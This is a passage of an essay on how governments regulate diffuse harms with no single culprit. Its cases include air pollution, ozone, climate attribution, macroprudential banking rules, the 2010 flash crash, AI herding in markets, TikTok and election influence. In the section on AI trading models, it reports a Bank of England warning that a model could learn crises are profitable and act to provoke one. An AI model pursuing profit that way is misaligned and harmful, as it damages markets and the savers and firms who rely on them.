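Air pollution from traffic is about as diffuse as farm runoff, but American law has controlled it far more successfully. Since 1970, the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to set outdoor air standards for common pollutants, currently six, including ozone, lead and fine particles. If the air in a city exceeds a standard, the state must produce a plan to clean it up, regardless of who polluted it. A state that doesn't can lose federal highway money, and the EPA can impose its own plan. A company that wants to build a large new plant in the area must arrange emission cuts elsewhere that at least match what the plant will add.

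The daily-load system also starts from an ambient standard, but there are few consequences for anyone if farms exceed their allocation. Under air law, a failure to meet the standard gives somebody a duty to act, even if they did not cause the failure, and monitors show whether the action has worked. Combined emissions of the six pollutants fell by about 78% between 1970 and 2020, while the American economy more than tripled. Separate rules for vehicles, fuels and factories caused much of that fall, so it cannot all be attributed to the standards.

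The rules for vehicles mattered because regulators did not have to deal with every driver. Congress ordered a small number of car makers to cut some emissions from new cars by 90%, and the EPA reduced lead by regulating petrol. Officials met more resistance when they tried to make drivers have their cars inspected for emissions. Thomas told EPA Journal that strong opposition to inspections often came from cities that strongly supported environmental protection.

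Rules for AI developers would do less to prevent the loss of entry-level jobs than rules for car makers did to reduce pollution. Car makers could fit a catalytic converter, which removed much of the pollution while keeping the car useful. No comparable change to AI would preserve entry-level jobs while letting employers keep all the savings.

Ambient standards can also be met by moving pollution elsewhere. Some coal-fired power stations met their local standards by building taller chimneys, which spread the pollution over other states. In the same issue of EPA Journal, Terry Davies of the Conservation Foundation explained that acid rain had been so hard to control because American pollution laws relied on the states to carry them out, on the assumption that most of the damage would occur where the pollution began. A state had much less reason to spend money protecting another state's lakes.

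### Trading sulphur dioxide

In 1990, Congress dealt with acid rain by capping sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations across most of the country. The cap eventually limited emissions to about 9 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level. The government issued allowances for one ton of emissions each and let companies trade them. Power stations had to measure their emissions continuously. At the end of the year, a company without enough allowances had to make up the excess and pay a fine of $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation.

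Trading lowered the cost of meeting the cap. Suppose two power stations must cut 100 tons between them, and each ton costs $100 to cut at the first and $500 at the second. If each cuts 50 tons, the total cost is $5,000 + $25,000 = $30,000. If the first cuts all 100 tons, the cost is $10,000. The first can sell 50 allowances to the second at $300 each, which leaves both better off than under equal cuts.

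By 2010, power stations emitted about 5 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year, down from nearly 16 million in 1990. Railway deregulation helped by making low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport, and later rules pushed emissions well below the original cap. Trading was only one cause of the decline, but companies had to meet the cap whatever coal cost.

The sulphur dioxide programme shows that a government can limit a diffuse harm with no provable culprit, as long as it can measure each contribution. Nobody had to establish which power station had damaged which lake, because the government knew every major contributor and could put a meter in each chimney. Governments can't measure contributions this way for farm runoff or for the change in entry-level hiring. Officials have no agreed way to count how many entry-level jobs each employer's software has displaced.

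### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Hundreds of millions of people used these products lawfully, and no one could trace a case of skin cancer to a particular spray can. British scientists reported severe seasonal thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In February 1987, the EPA's experts still classed ozone depletion as a high risk that received little effort, but governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol that September.

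The Montreal Protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments phased them out. It limits each country's production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tons, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70 tons. Officials could calculate this from manufacturers' and customs records, without counting the refrigerators that contained CFCs.

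CFCs were easier to regulate because only a few companies made them. The largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. It had resisted regulation for years, but supported international limits from 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Companies like DuPont could sell substitutes, so a ban threatened them less than it would have threatened a firm without any. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

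Countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Monitoring the shared atmosphere also revealed cheating before anyone had identified who was responsible. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers then traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

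Blame may have helped the Montreal Protocol, since the ozone hole frightened people and some campaigners boycotted spray cans. But cheap substitutes were probably more important. Governments have known about climate change for as long as the protocol has existed, but they have been much slower to limit fossil fuels, which for most of that time were harder to replace.

### Tracing climate damage to producers

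Climate change has billions of contributors, but researchers have attributed a large share of it to a small number of companies. They use records of how much coal, oil and gas each company extracted to calculate the emissions from producing and burning it. Richard Heede used this method in *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to fossil fuel and cement producers, 1854–2010* (2014) to attribute 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to 90 producers.

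It is easier to trace emissions to a company than to trace the damage those emissions cause. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin used a climate model to estimate how much cooler the world would have been without one company's emissions. They then estimated how much less extreme heat each region would have had, and how much the additional heat had reduced economic output. They estimated that Chevron's emissions caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in extreme-heat losses from 1991 to 2020.

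The range is wide because uncertainty accumulates at each step. The calculation is also a version of the but-for test, because it removes one company's emissions and leaves everyone else's unchanged. If rivals would have replaced 80% of the company's fuel, its absence would have prevented only about a fifth of the damage. Most of the emissions come from burning the fuel, so it is a matter of judgment whether to assign them to the company that extracted it, the power station that burned it, or the household that used the electricity.

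Vermont and New York have used similar accounting to demand money from fossil fuel companies, through "climate superfund" laws passed in May and December 2024. The laws take their name and approach from the waste programme, which *Unfinished Business* ranked well below global warming on ecological and welfare risk. New York planned to collect $75 billion over 25 years from large fossil fuel producers and refiners, according to their emissions from 2000 to 2024. A company with 5% of the covered emissions would owe $3.75 billion, or $150 million a year. The state would spend the money on adapting to climate change. It would not need to prove that a company had been careless or had caused any particular flood.

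Two federal judges have rejected New York's climate superfund law. Brenda Sannes struck it down on 31 August 2026, in a case brought by 22 Republican state attorneys general and other opponents (The Jerusalem Post, *New York cannot enforce law demanding companies pay climate change superfund*). On 23 September, P. Kevin Castel permanently barred the state from enforcing it (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*). Both judges held that the federal Clean Air Act and the federal government's power over foreign affairs override the law. Their rulings concern who may regulate global emissions, so they largely do not address the scientific case for attribution.

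The federal government has also sued to block Vermont's law on the same grounds, and that case was still pending when the court first ruled in the New York case, according to the Justice Department's *New York Judge Blocks State of New York’s Unconstitutional Climate Superfund Act* (2026). The Supreme Court has taken up a separate case about lawsuits against fossil fuel companies and may settle some of the underlying questions first. Experts quoted in Law360's *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights* think that case could matter more than the New York decision. Brown (2026), in *Judge blocks NY ‘climate Superfund’ law in closely watched case*, points out that the New York ruling may discourage other states from passing similar laws.

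Attribution partly corrects the tendency to name too few culprits. It replaces the claim that everyone is responsible for climate change with an estimate of each large producer's contribution, so those companies can no longer point only to their customers' habits. The estimates could also help a government decide how to divide a tax or a cap.

As a way to pay for damage, though, it repeats much of the bias. A charge for emissions from 2000 to 2024 does not depend on what a company extracts next year, so it gives the company little direct reason to extract less. Companies might extract less if they expected further charges, but a cap or tax on current emissions would influence them more reliably. New York also made its adaptation funding depend on finding someone to blame and defending that choice in court. It could have paid for the same flood defences from general taxes, but its residents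 would then have borne costs that the oil companies helped to create.

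## Financial regulation before and after 2008

An environmental agency often knows what a pollutant does but cannot tell who released it. Bank supervisors before 2008 had nearly the opposite problem. They could inspect each bank down to its individual loans but knew much less about how the banks would affect one another if they all tried to become safer at once.

### How sound banks can sink one another

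A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to assets, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Real rules count risky assets more heavily than safe ones, but this example treats all assets the same. Suppose the minimum is 8%, and three banks each have $90 billion of debt and $100 billion of assets, including $50 billion of the same type of bond. Each bank's ratio is 10%.

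Bank A loses $3 billion on a bad loan, so its capital falls to $7 billion and its ratio to 7.2%. At the current price, it could return to 8% by selling $9.5 billion of bonds and repaying debt with the money. But its sales lower the price, which reduces its capital again and forces it to sell more. Suppose bonds have lost 5% of their value by the time it finishes selling.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
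|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio after A's bad loan | 7.2% | 10% | 10% |
| Capital once bonds lose 5% | $4.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Ratio at that price, before any sales | 4.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Sales needed to return to 8% | $38.25 billion | $3.75 billion | $3.75 billion |

B and C are now below the minimum, although neither made a bad loan or broke a rule. When they sell bonds too, the price falls again, which may push A back under 8%. The original $3 billion loss has already cost the three banks $10.5 billion.

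Bank A is a but-for cause of the other banks' trouble, but it sold bonds because its supervisor required it to restore its ratio. It could have met the requirement at the start by raising about $830 million from shareholders, without selling any bonds. A supervisor responsible only for Bank A has little reason to care which method the bank chooses.

Bear Stearns, Washington Mutual, Lehman Brothers, Wachovia and Merrill Lynch all reported capital ratios above 12% in their last quarterly accounts before they failed or had to sell themselves in 2008. The international minimum was 8%. Some of those ratios were overstated because the banks had not yet recognised all their losses, so fire sales are only part of the explanation. But meeting the standard for individual banks gave little protection.

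### A warning in 2000

Eight years earlier, Crockett (2000), then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had told supervisors that their approach was incomplete. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* distinguished between two aims. Microprudential policy tries to stop individual institutions from failing, while macroprudential policy tries to limit the damage to the economy when large parts of the financial system get into trouble together. Crockett compared the system to a portfolio of shares. A macroprudential regulator cares about the value of the whole portfolio, while a microprudential one gives each share separate and equal attention.

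Crockett disputed the maxim that the financial system is stable as long as every institution is sound. He thought that not every bank needs to be sound, because the economy can survive the occasional failure. He also thought that prudence by each bank is not enough to keep the system stable. In a recession, it is prudent for one bank to lend more cautiously, but if all of them do so, the recession deepens and more of their existing loans go bad. He argued that risk builds up during booms, when asset prices are high and measured risk is at its lowest, so banks should strengthen their defences then.

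Crockett suggested that financiers copy one another partly to limit blame if things go wrong. He also observed that the public tends to treat a bank's failure as a failure by its supervisors, which encourages them to keep weak banks open. If he was right, fear of blame encourages banks to take the same risks and supervisors to focus on individual banks. But he was arguing from experience in a speech, and he gave other reasons for the microprudential focus, such as laws that required supervisors to protect depositors.

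In October 2006, the year before the crisis began, Crockett's successor, Knight, returned to the subject at the same conference. In *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, Knight (2006) found that the macroprudential view had gained ground but still faced analytical, institutional and political hurdles.

Regulators must have known the problem was serious. Crockett cited International Monetary Fund estimates that the direct costs of banking crises had exceeded 10% of national income in more than a dozen cases over the previous 15 years. Governments still neglected this diffuse harm, though they also lacked agreed ways to measure it, and few politicians wanted to restrain a boom.

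### Buffers, stress tests and new committees

After the crisis, governments adopted much of what Crockett had recommended. Claudio Borio, also of the Bank for International Settlements, describes two dimensions of macroprudential policy: how risk in the system changes over time, and how it is distributed across the system at a given moment.

The countercyclical capital buffer deals with the first. Under the Basel III agreement of 2010, national regulators can require banks to hold extra capital during a boom, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and drop the requirement in a downturn. Suppose that 2.5 percentage points of the 8% minimum in the example were such a buffer, and A's bad loan came at the start of a recession. The regulator could cut the minimum to 5.5%. Bank A, at 7.2%, would not have to sell anything, and B and C would lose nothing.

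To address the second dimension, regulators require more capital from the largest and most connected banks, whose failure would do the most damage. They also run stress tests, which estimate how much each bank would lose in an imagined recession. In the first big American test, in 2009, officials examined 19 companies and told ten to raise about $75 billion in total. They set the amounts in dollars, so a bank could not comply simply by selling assets as Bank A did.

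After 2008, new bodies took responsibility for the financial system as a whole. The European Systemic Risk Board can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot enforce them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has stronger powers, including control of Britain's countercyclical capital buffer.

One of the committee's measures resembles the ambient standards in environmental law. In 2014, the committee decided to limit loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of a lender's new mortgages. The rule does not forbid any single loan, because a large loan can be safe for a particular household. In 2025, the committee recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15% as long as the total across all lenders stayed near that level, because it was concerned with the combined amount of risky debt.

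### Evidence on the new tools

Spain had tried a similar idea from 2000, requiring banks to set aside more money against future losses when lending was growing quickly. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) compared firms whose banks had larger buffers with firms whose banks had smaller ones. When the crisis came, an additional percentage point of capital buffer increased the credit available to a firm by about 9 percentage points and its employment by about 6. The buffers reduced the harm to borrowers but were far too small to prevent a severe Spanish banking crisis.

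Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven (2017) studied a wider range of policies in 119 countries between 2000 and 2013. Countries that used them more had slower credit growth, especially in lending to households. The association was weaker in countries with large and open financial systems, partly because borrowers could turn to lenders abroad. Governments often introduce such rules in response to a boom, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

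Britain released its buffer in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, by cutting the requirement from 1% to zero. The Bank of England said this would support up to £190 billion of lending. Banks kept lending, but the government was also guaranteeing many of their loans, so the buffer's contribution is uncertain. Regulators can release a buffer only if banks have already built it up, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had never set its version above zero by 2025.

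Stress tests have a mixed record. The American test of 2009 helped restore confidence in the banks. In Europe, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had grown so quickly that it had not yet faced the Federal Reserve's test. Passing might not have meant much anyway, because the main scenario in 2022 assumed falling interest rates, and the bank's losses came from rising rates.

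The Federal Reserve is making its stress tests more predictable. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed's board voted 6–1 to average each bank's results over two years and to invite comments on its scenarios and models annually. Banks will find it easier to plan, and outsiders may notice errors in the models. But if every bank knows which assets do well in the test, they may all buy those assets, which would recreate the problem in the three-bank example.

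The clearest failures of macroprudential policy have occurred outside banks. In March 2020, investment funds and other investors rushed to sell US government bonds, and the Federal Reserve bought roughly $1 trillion of them within a few weeks to steady the market. In September 2022, a sudden fall in British government bond prices forced pension funds that had invested with borrowed money to provide more collateral. They sold bonds to raise the cash, which lowered prices further, and the Bank of England had to buy £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the cycle. Banks held up well both times, which suggests that the new rules had made them safer, but the fire sales had moved to firms those rules did not cover.

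### Firms or activities

By 2008, the American International Group (AIG), an insurer, had sold so much protection against losses on mortgage investments that the government committed about $182 billion to its rescue. Congress anticipated that a crisis could start outside banks when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. The act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American regulators that the Treasury secretary chairs. If two-thirds of its voting members agree, including the chair, the council can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision by designating it, even if the company has done nothing wrong. The council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

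MetLife sued and won in March 2016. Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the council had ignored its own guidance, which said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. Instead, it had assumed that MetLife was in distress and examined the consequences. She also faulted the council for refusing to consider what designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, and by that October the council had released the other three companies. The council has designated no firm in more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

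The council's guidance has since changed with each administration. In 2019, it decided to look first at activities, such as a type of lending that many companies do, and to designate a company only as a last resort. In 2023, it dropped that order. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) proposes to restore it. CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank “Systemically Important” Designation* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the council would focus on activities across markets "rather than single out individual firms".

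The 2026 proposal would also raise the level of danger that justifies designation. The 2023 guidance required only that a company's distress could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The proposal would require a threat of "severe damage" to the wider economy. The council would also have to estimate how likely the company was to become distressed, and designate it only if the expected benefits justified the costs.

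That estimate could easily decide the outcome. Suppose a company's collapse would cost the economy $500 billion, and federal supervision would halve the chance of it. Supervision is then worth $2.5 billion a year if the chance of collapse is 1% a year, but only $250 million if it is 0.1%. Supervision that costs $1 billion a year would be worthwhile only in the first case, yet nobody can reliably distinguish between such small probabilities. AIG had a double-A credit rating until the day before its rescue, so a council using this test in 2007 might well have left it alone.

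Supporters of the activities approach reasonably argue that if one insurer has to hold more capital than its rivals, customers may move to the rivals and take the risk with them, whereas a rule for the activity would cover every insurer. Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was more hostile to designation. In a speech reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC’s Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025), he called it "misguided from the start" and warned that an activist council could use it to punish companies. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) argues that the proposed guidance would erode the council's authority over large insurers, mortgage lenders and private equity firms.

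An activities approach seems well suited to diffuse harm because it does not depend on finding one company that matters, but the council has limited power to carry it out. The council can place a designated company under federal supervision, and it can designate payment, clearing and settlement activities for additional regulation. For other activities it can only recommend rules, which the relevant regulator may decline to adopt if it explains why. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) points out that the council would have to try the activities approach before it could begin a formal review of a company. The proposal therefore directs the council to start where its powers are usually weakest.

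Designation has already fallen out of use. Federal inspectors general found in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the council's designations committee never met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had no company under consideration. Other committees met regularly to monitor risks, and the auditors found no fault with the council's efforts. In July 2026 the council was still working on its final guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

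This history only partly fits the culprit-bias claim. Congress gave the council broad power over named companies and much narrower power over activities, as one would expect if the claim were true. But the language of blame has worked against designating companies. Critics see designation as an accusation against a company that has done nothing wrong, although its purpose is to prevent a harm that might have no culprit if it occurred.

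### The flash crash of May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered in little more than half an hour. Investigators have offered explanations with and without an identifiable culprit, so the crash is a rare chance to see which kind of explanation leads to reform.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published the official account that September. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the market. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another.

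The program sold more as trading volume rose, as if higher volume meant the market could absorb more. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program with a 9% target sells 900. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fall stopped after an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds. Meanwhile, buyers disappeared from parts of the stock market, and some shares traded for a penny.

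In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied the market's structure using records of every trade in these contracts on that day and the three days before. Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC, and an early version of the research informed the official report. The team sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour and classed only 16 as high-frequency traders. During the crash, these traders held few contracts and got rid of them quickly, as they did on any other day. This was harmless in normal conditions, but it meant they could not absorb a very large sale. On this account, the conditions for a crash existed before anyone placed the order.

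The explanation with a villain came almost five years later, in April 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, his fake sell orders at times made up more than a fifth of all sell orders for these futures, and he made about $879,000. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. In 2020, a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention.

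The conviction did not establish that Sarao had caused the crash, because neither offence required proof of that. He switched off his spoofing program shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reconstructed the trading and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused it. The CFTC claimed only that he had contributed to an imbalance of orders that was one of the conditions behind the crash. This claim is compatible with the official account, which did not mention him.

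| Explanation | Reforms that fit it |
|---|---|
| Prices fell faster than buyers could respond | Pauses in trading of single shares from June 2010, replaced by limits on price movements from 2013; lower thresholds for halting the whole market |
| Brokers posted absurd prices at which they never expected to trade | A ban on such quotes from December 2010 |
| Regulators needed months to reconstruct the trading | A 2012 rule requiring a single record of orders across stock and options markets |
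| A manipulator misled other traders | Prosecutions for spoofing |

Most of these reforms did not depend on identifying a culprit. The SEC approved the first pauses in June 2010, five weeks after the crash and nearly five years before anyone arrested Sarao. Even when Congress outlawed spoofing by name in July 2010, no one had connected him to the crash. This sequence supports the idea that a sudden, visible event can lead to regulation without anyone to blame. Short trading pauses also cost the industry little, which may have helped.

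The reforms worked reasonably well. The new market-wide rules halted American share trading on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way. On 24 August 2015, however, the rules for individual securities triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many in funds that hold baskets of shares. Some pauses added to the confusion because traders could not price a fund while part of the market was closed.

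### AI models that trade alike

AI could make this kind of coordination more common. Suppose ten funds each use a separate AI model, and each model has a 5% chance in a given year of wrongly selling everything on a particular day. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least six funds make one on that day is about 3 in a million. If all ten funds use the same model, the chance is 1 in 20. Each fund's risk is 5% in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the funds one at a time would see no difference.

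In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of similar models could lead firms to take similar positions and sell at the same time under stress. It also said a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely. That model would have an identifiable owner, but there might be no identifiable culprit for a sell-off involving many firms.

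Banks can also depend on the same supplier without trading alike. When British financial firms named their outside suppliers of AI models in a 2024 Bank of England survey, three companies accounted for 44% of the answers. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* describes a Canadian regulators' report that used a global computer outage in July 2024 as a case study. The outage caused about $5.4 billion in losses. The culprit was a faulty update from one security company, but the losses were so large because so many customers had separately chosen the same product.

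The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, has followed both problems. The FSB (2025) proposed indicators to help authorities monitor AI adoption and how easily firms could replace a supplier. In August 2026, its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20 governments that the most immediate concern was the effect of the most advanced AI on cyberattacks (FSB, 2026). He also asked governments to support the safe release of AI models. According to Phoebe Seers of Reuters, he warned that dependence on a handful of technology companies could undermine confidence across the financial system. The letter ranked cyberattacks, an attributable harm, first, but their effects could spread so far because of a diffuse problem, dependence on a few companies.

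The board is also concerned about the debt that finances AI investment. In November 2026, its members discussed how rapidly that debt was growing, according to the Japanese news report *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If AI companies' revenues or valuations fall short of expectations, borrowers could struggle to repay. That would be a traditional boom and bust of the kind Crockett described, and it could happen without any AI system malfunctioning.

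The board's most detailed response is 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (FinTech Global, 2026) describes three groups of practices, covering governance within a firm, AI risks from development to use, and cyber and supplier risks. The board finalised them in October, and *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that safe adoption will remain on its agenda in 2027. The practices should make individual firms more careful, but ten funds could each follow all of them and still choose the same model. The board also cannot enforce the practices and relies on national authorities to make rules.

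National and European authorities have more power over suppliers than over herding. Under an EU law that took effect in January 2025, supervisors can inspect technology companies on which the financial system depends and fine those that refuse to cooperate. That November, they named 19 such companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer. In Britain's similar system, the Treasury decides which suppliers to cover. In the United States, bank regulators can examine some services that suppliers provide to banks, but the Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate only companies that are mainly financial, which rules out most AI developers.

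None of these powers limits how many firms may use the same trading model. Regulators could test how firms' models respond to the same imagined shock, demand more capital where responses are too similar, or halt trading once prices start to fall. The American council would have to recommend the first two to other regulators. It has an AI working group, and the Treasury's summary of its July 2026 meeting mentions a briefing on AI's implications for labour markets. The council could therefore notice something like the hiring change, but it would have grounds to recommend action only if lost wages threatened the financial system, for example because many young workers stopped repaying their loans.

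## Social media, foreign apps and pricing algorithms

One explanation of the 2010 flash crash identified a culprit and another did not. Lawmakers have faced similar pairs of explanations for harms involving personal data, election influence and pricing software, and could either act against a named party or write rules for conduct that many companies shared. The European Union has tried a third approach, requiring large platforms to look for risks to society before anyone has proved wrongdoing.

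### TikTok and the privacy bills

In March 2024, members of the House introduced a bill to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok's American business. If it refused, American app stores and web hosts would have to drop the app. President Biden signed the bill 50 days later as part of a foreign aid package. Supporters feared that China's government could obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users and secretly influence which videos they watched.

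The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), although the government admitted it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), relying on the danger to users' data rather than the fear of propaganda. TikTok objected that the law left out other apps that could collect just as much data, but the justices replied that Congress may deal with a problem one part at a time.

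President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement while investors negotiated. In January 2026, a group that included Oracle and Silver Lake took control of TikTok's American business, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law treats an app as foreign-controlled. Masnick, Bode and Gellis, in *bytedance*, point out that Americans kept using the same app that politicians had called a security nightmare. That August, the White House lifted its ban on TikTok on federal devices, citing the new owners (PYMNTS, *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership*, 2026). The sale changed who could demand the data, but the law did not limit how much the app could collect.

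Bills that would have limited data collection by every large platform did much worse. In July 2022, a House committee voted 53 to 2 to approve the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would broadly have restricted companies to the data they needed to provide a service. The bill never reached the House floor, partly because Californian politicians feared it would override their state's stronger law. Its successor collapsed in June 2024, two months after the TikTok law passed, when a committee cancelled a vote on it.

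House Republicans tried again in 2026 with a draft privacy bill that they presented as an alternative to Europe's rules (Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). Supporters called it a common-sense extension of nearly two dozen state laws, while opponents said it favoured companies over consumers (Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*). Congress has plenty of proposals. Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy services, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September (*Federal privacy legislation in 2026*, 2026).

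National security explains part of the difference. A hostile government could use location records to follow soldiers or blackmail officials, which an advertiser has little reason to do. But it does not need to own an app if it can buy the same records. Congress recognised this and, in the package that contained the TikTok law, also barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies they control. The House had approved the ban by 414 votes to none. Brokers could still sell the same records to almost any other buyer.

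A narrow bill seems to do better when the buyer it restricts is a foreign adversary, even if narrow bills generally pass more easily than comprehensive ones. A third bill from the same spring, also narrow, would have stopped American police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House by only 219 votes to 199 and died in the Senate. The comparison is imperfect because many legislators thought the agencies needed the data.

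Judging by free-speech law alone, the TikTok law should have been harder to pass than a privacy law, because closing an app that 170 million people use to speak raises harder constitutional questions than limiting what companies record. Lobbying is a better explanation. A data broker loses little by giving up Chinese customers, whereas a general privacy law would threaten its main business. But organised opposition does not always succeed. TikTok also lobbied hard and its users flooded congressional offices with calls, yet the law passed. The comprehensive privacy bills also raised disputes over whether to override state laws and whether individuals could sue, which the TikTok law avoided. Culprit bias probably helped the TikTok law pass, but those disputes might have defeated the privacy bills even without it.

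### Russian accounts and ordinary persuasion

Before the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran thousands of social media accounts that posed as Americans. Facebook estimated that the agency's posts might have reached 126 million people. American prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three Russian companies in 2018, and a Senate committee published a five-volume report on Russian interference.

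In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who encountered the Russian posts changed their minds. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the election campaign and, with permission, examined which accounts those users followed. They then estimated how many Russian posts could have appeared in each person's feed and compared that number with changes in the person's answers.

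In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were unlikely to vote for Hillary Clinton anyway. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting.

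The study cannot rule out a small effect that mattered. One per cent of the sample is only about 15 people, too few to reveal much about heavy exposure. A simple percentage from a survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, while Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each. Repeated surveys can be more precise, but probably not enough to detect an effect that small. The data also covered only Twitter and showed which posts people could have seen, not which ones they read. The study did not examine the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked, which got far more news coverage than most of the fake accounts.

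The evidence on Cambridge Analytica is similar. The company obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users and boasted that it could target voters by personality. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 over privacy failures, including this one. Britain's data regulator later concluded that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. Those methods may not have achieved much, because campaigns generally struggle to change votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, zero effect on people's choice of candidate. Most of the experiments tested letters, calls and visits rather than online advertising.

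In the diffuse version of this harm, voters become angrier or worse informed because of how platforms ordinarily rank posts and what domestic politicians and media publish. The measured effects are small here too. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to feeds that showed the newest posts first, for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarisation did not measurably change.

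That experiment could not test whether ranking had changed politics as a whole. If politicians write angrier posts because angry posts rank well, someone with a chronological feed still sees the angrier posts. Comparing the experiment's two groups would miss any effect that reached both. Experiments may understate many diffuse harms for the same reason.

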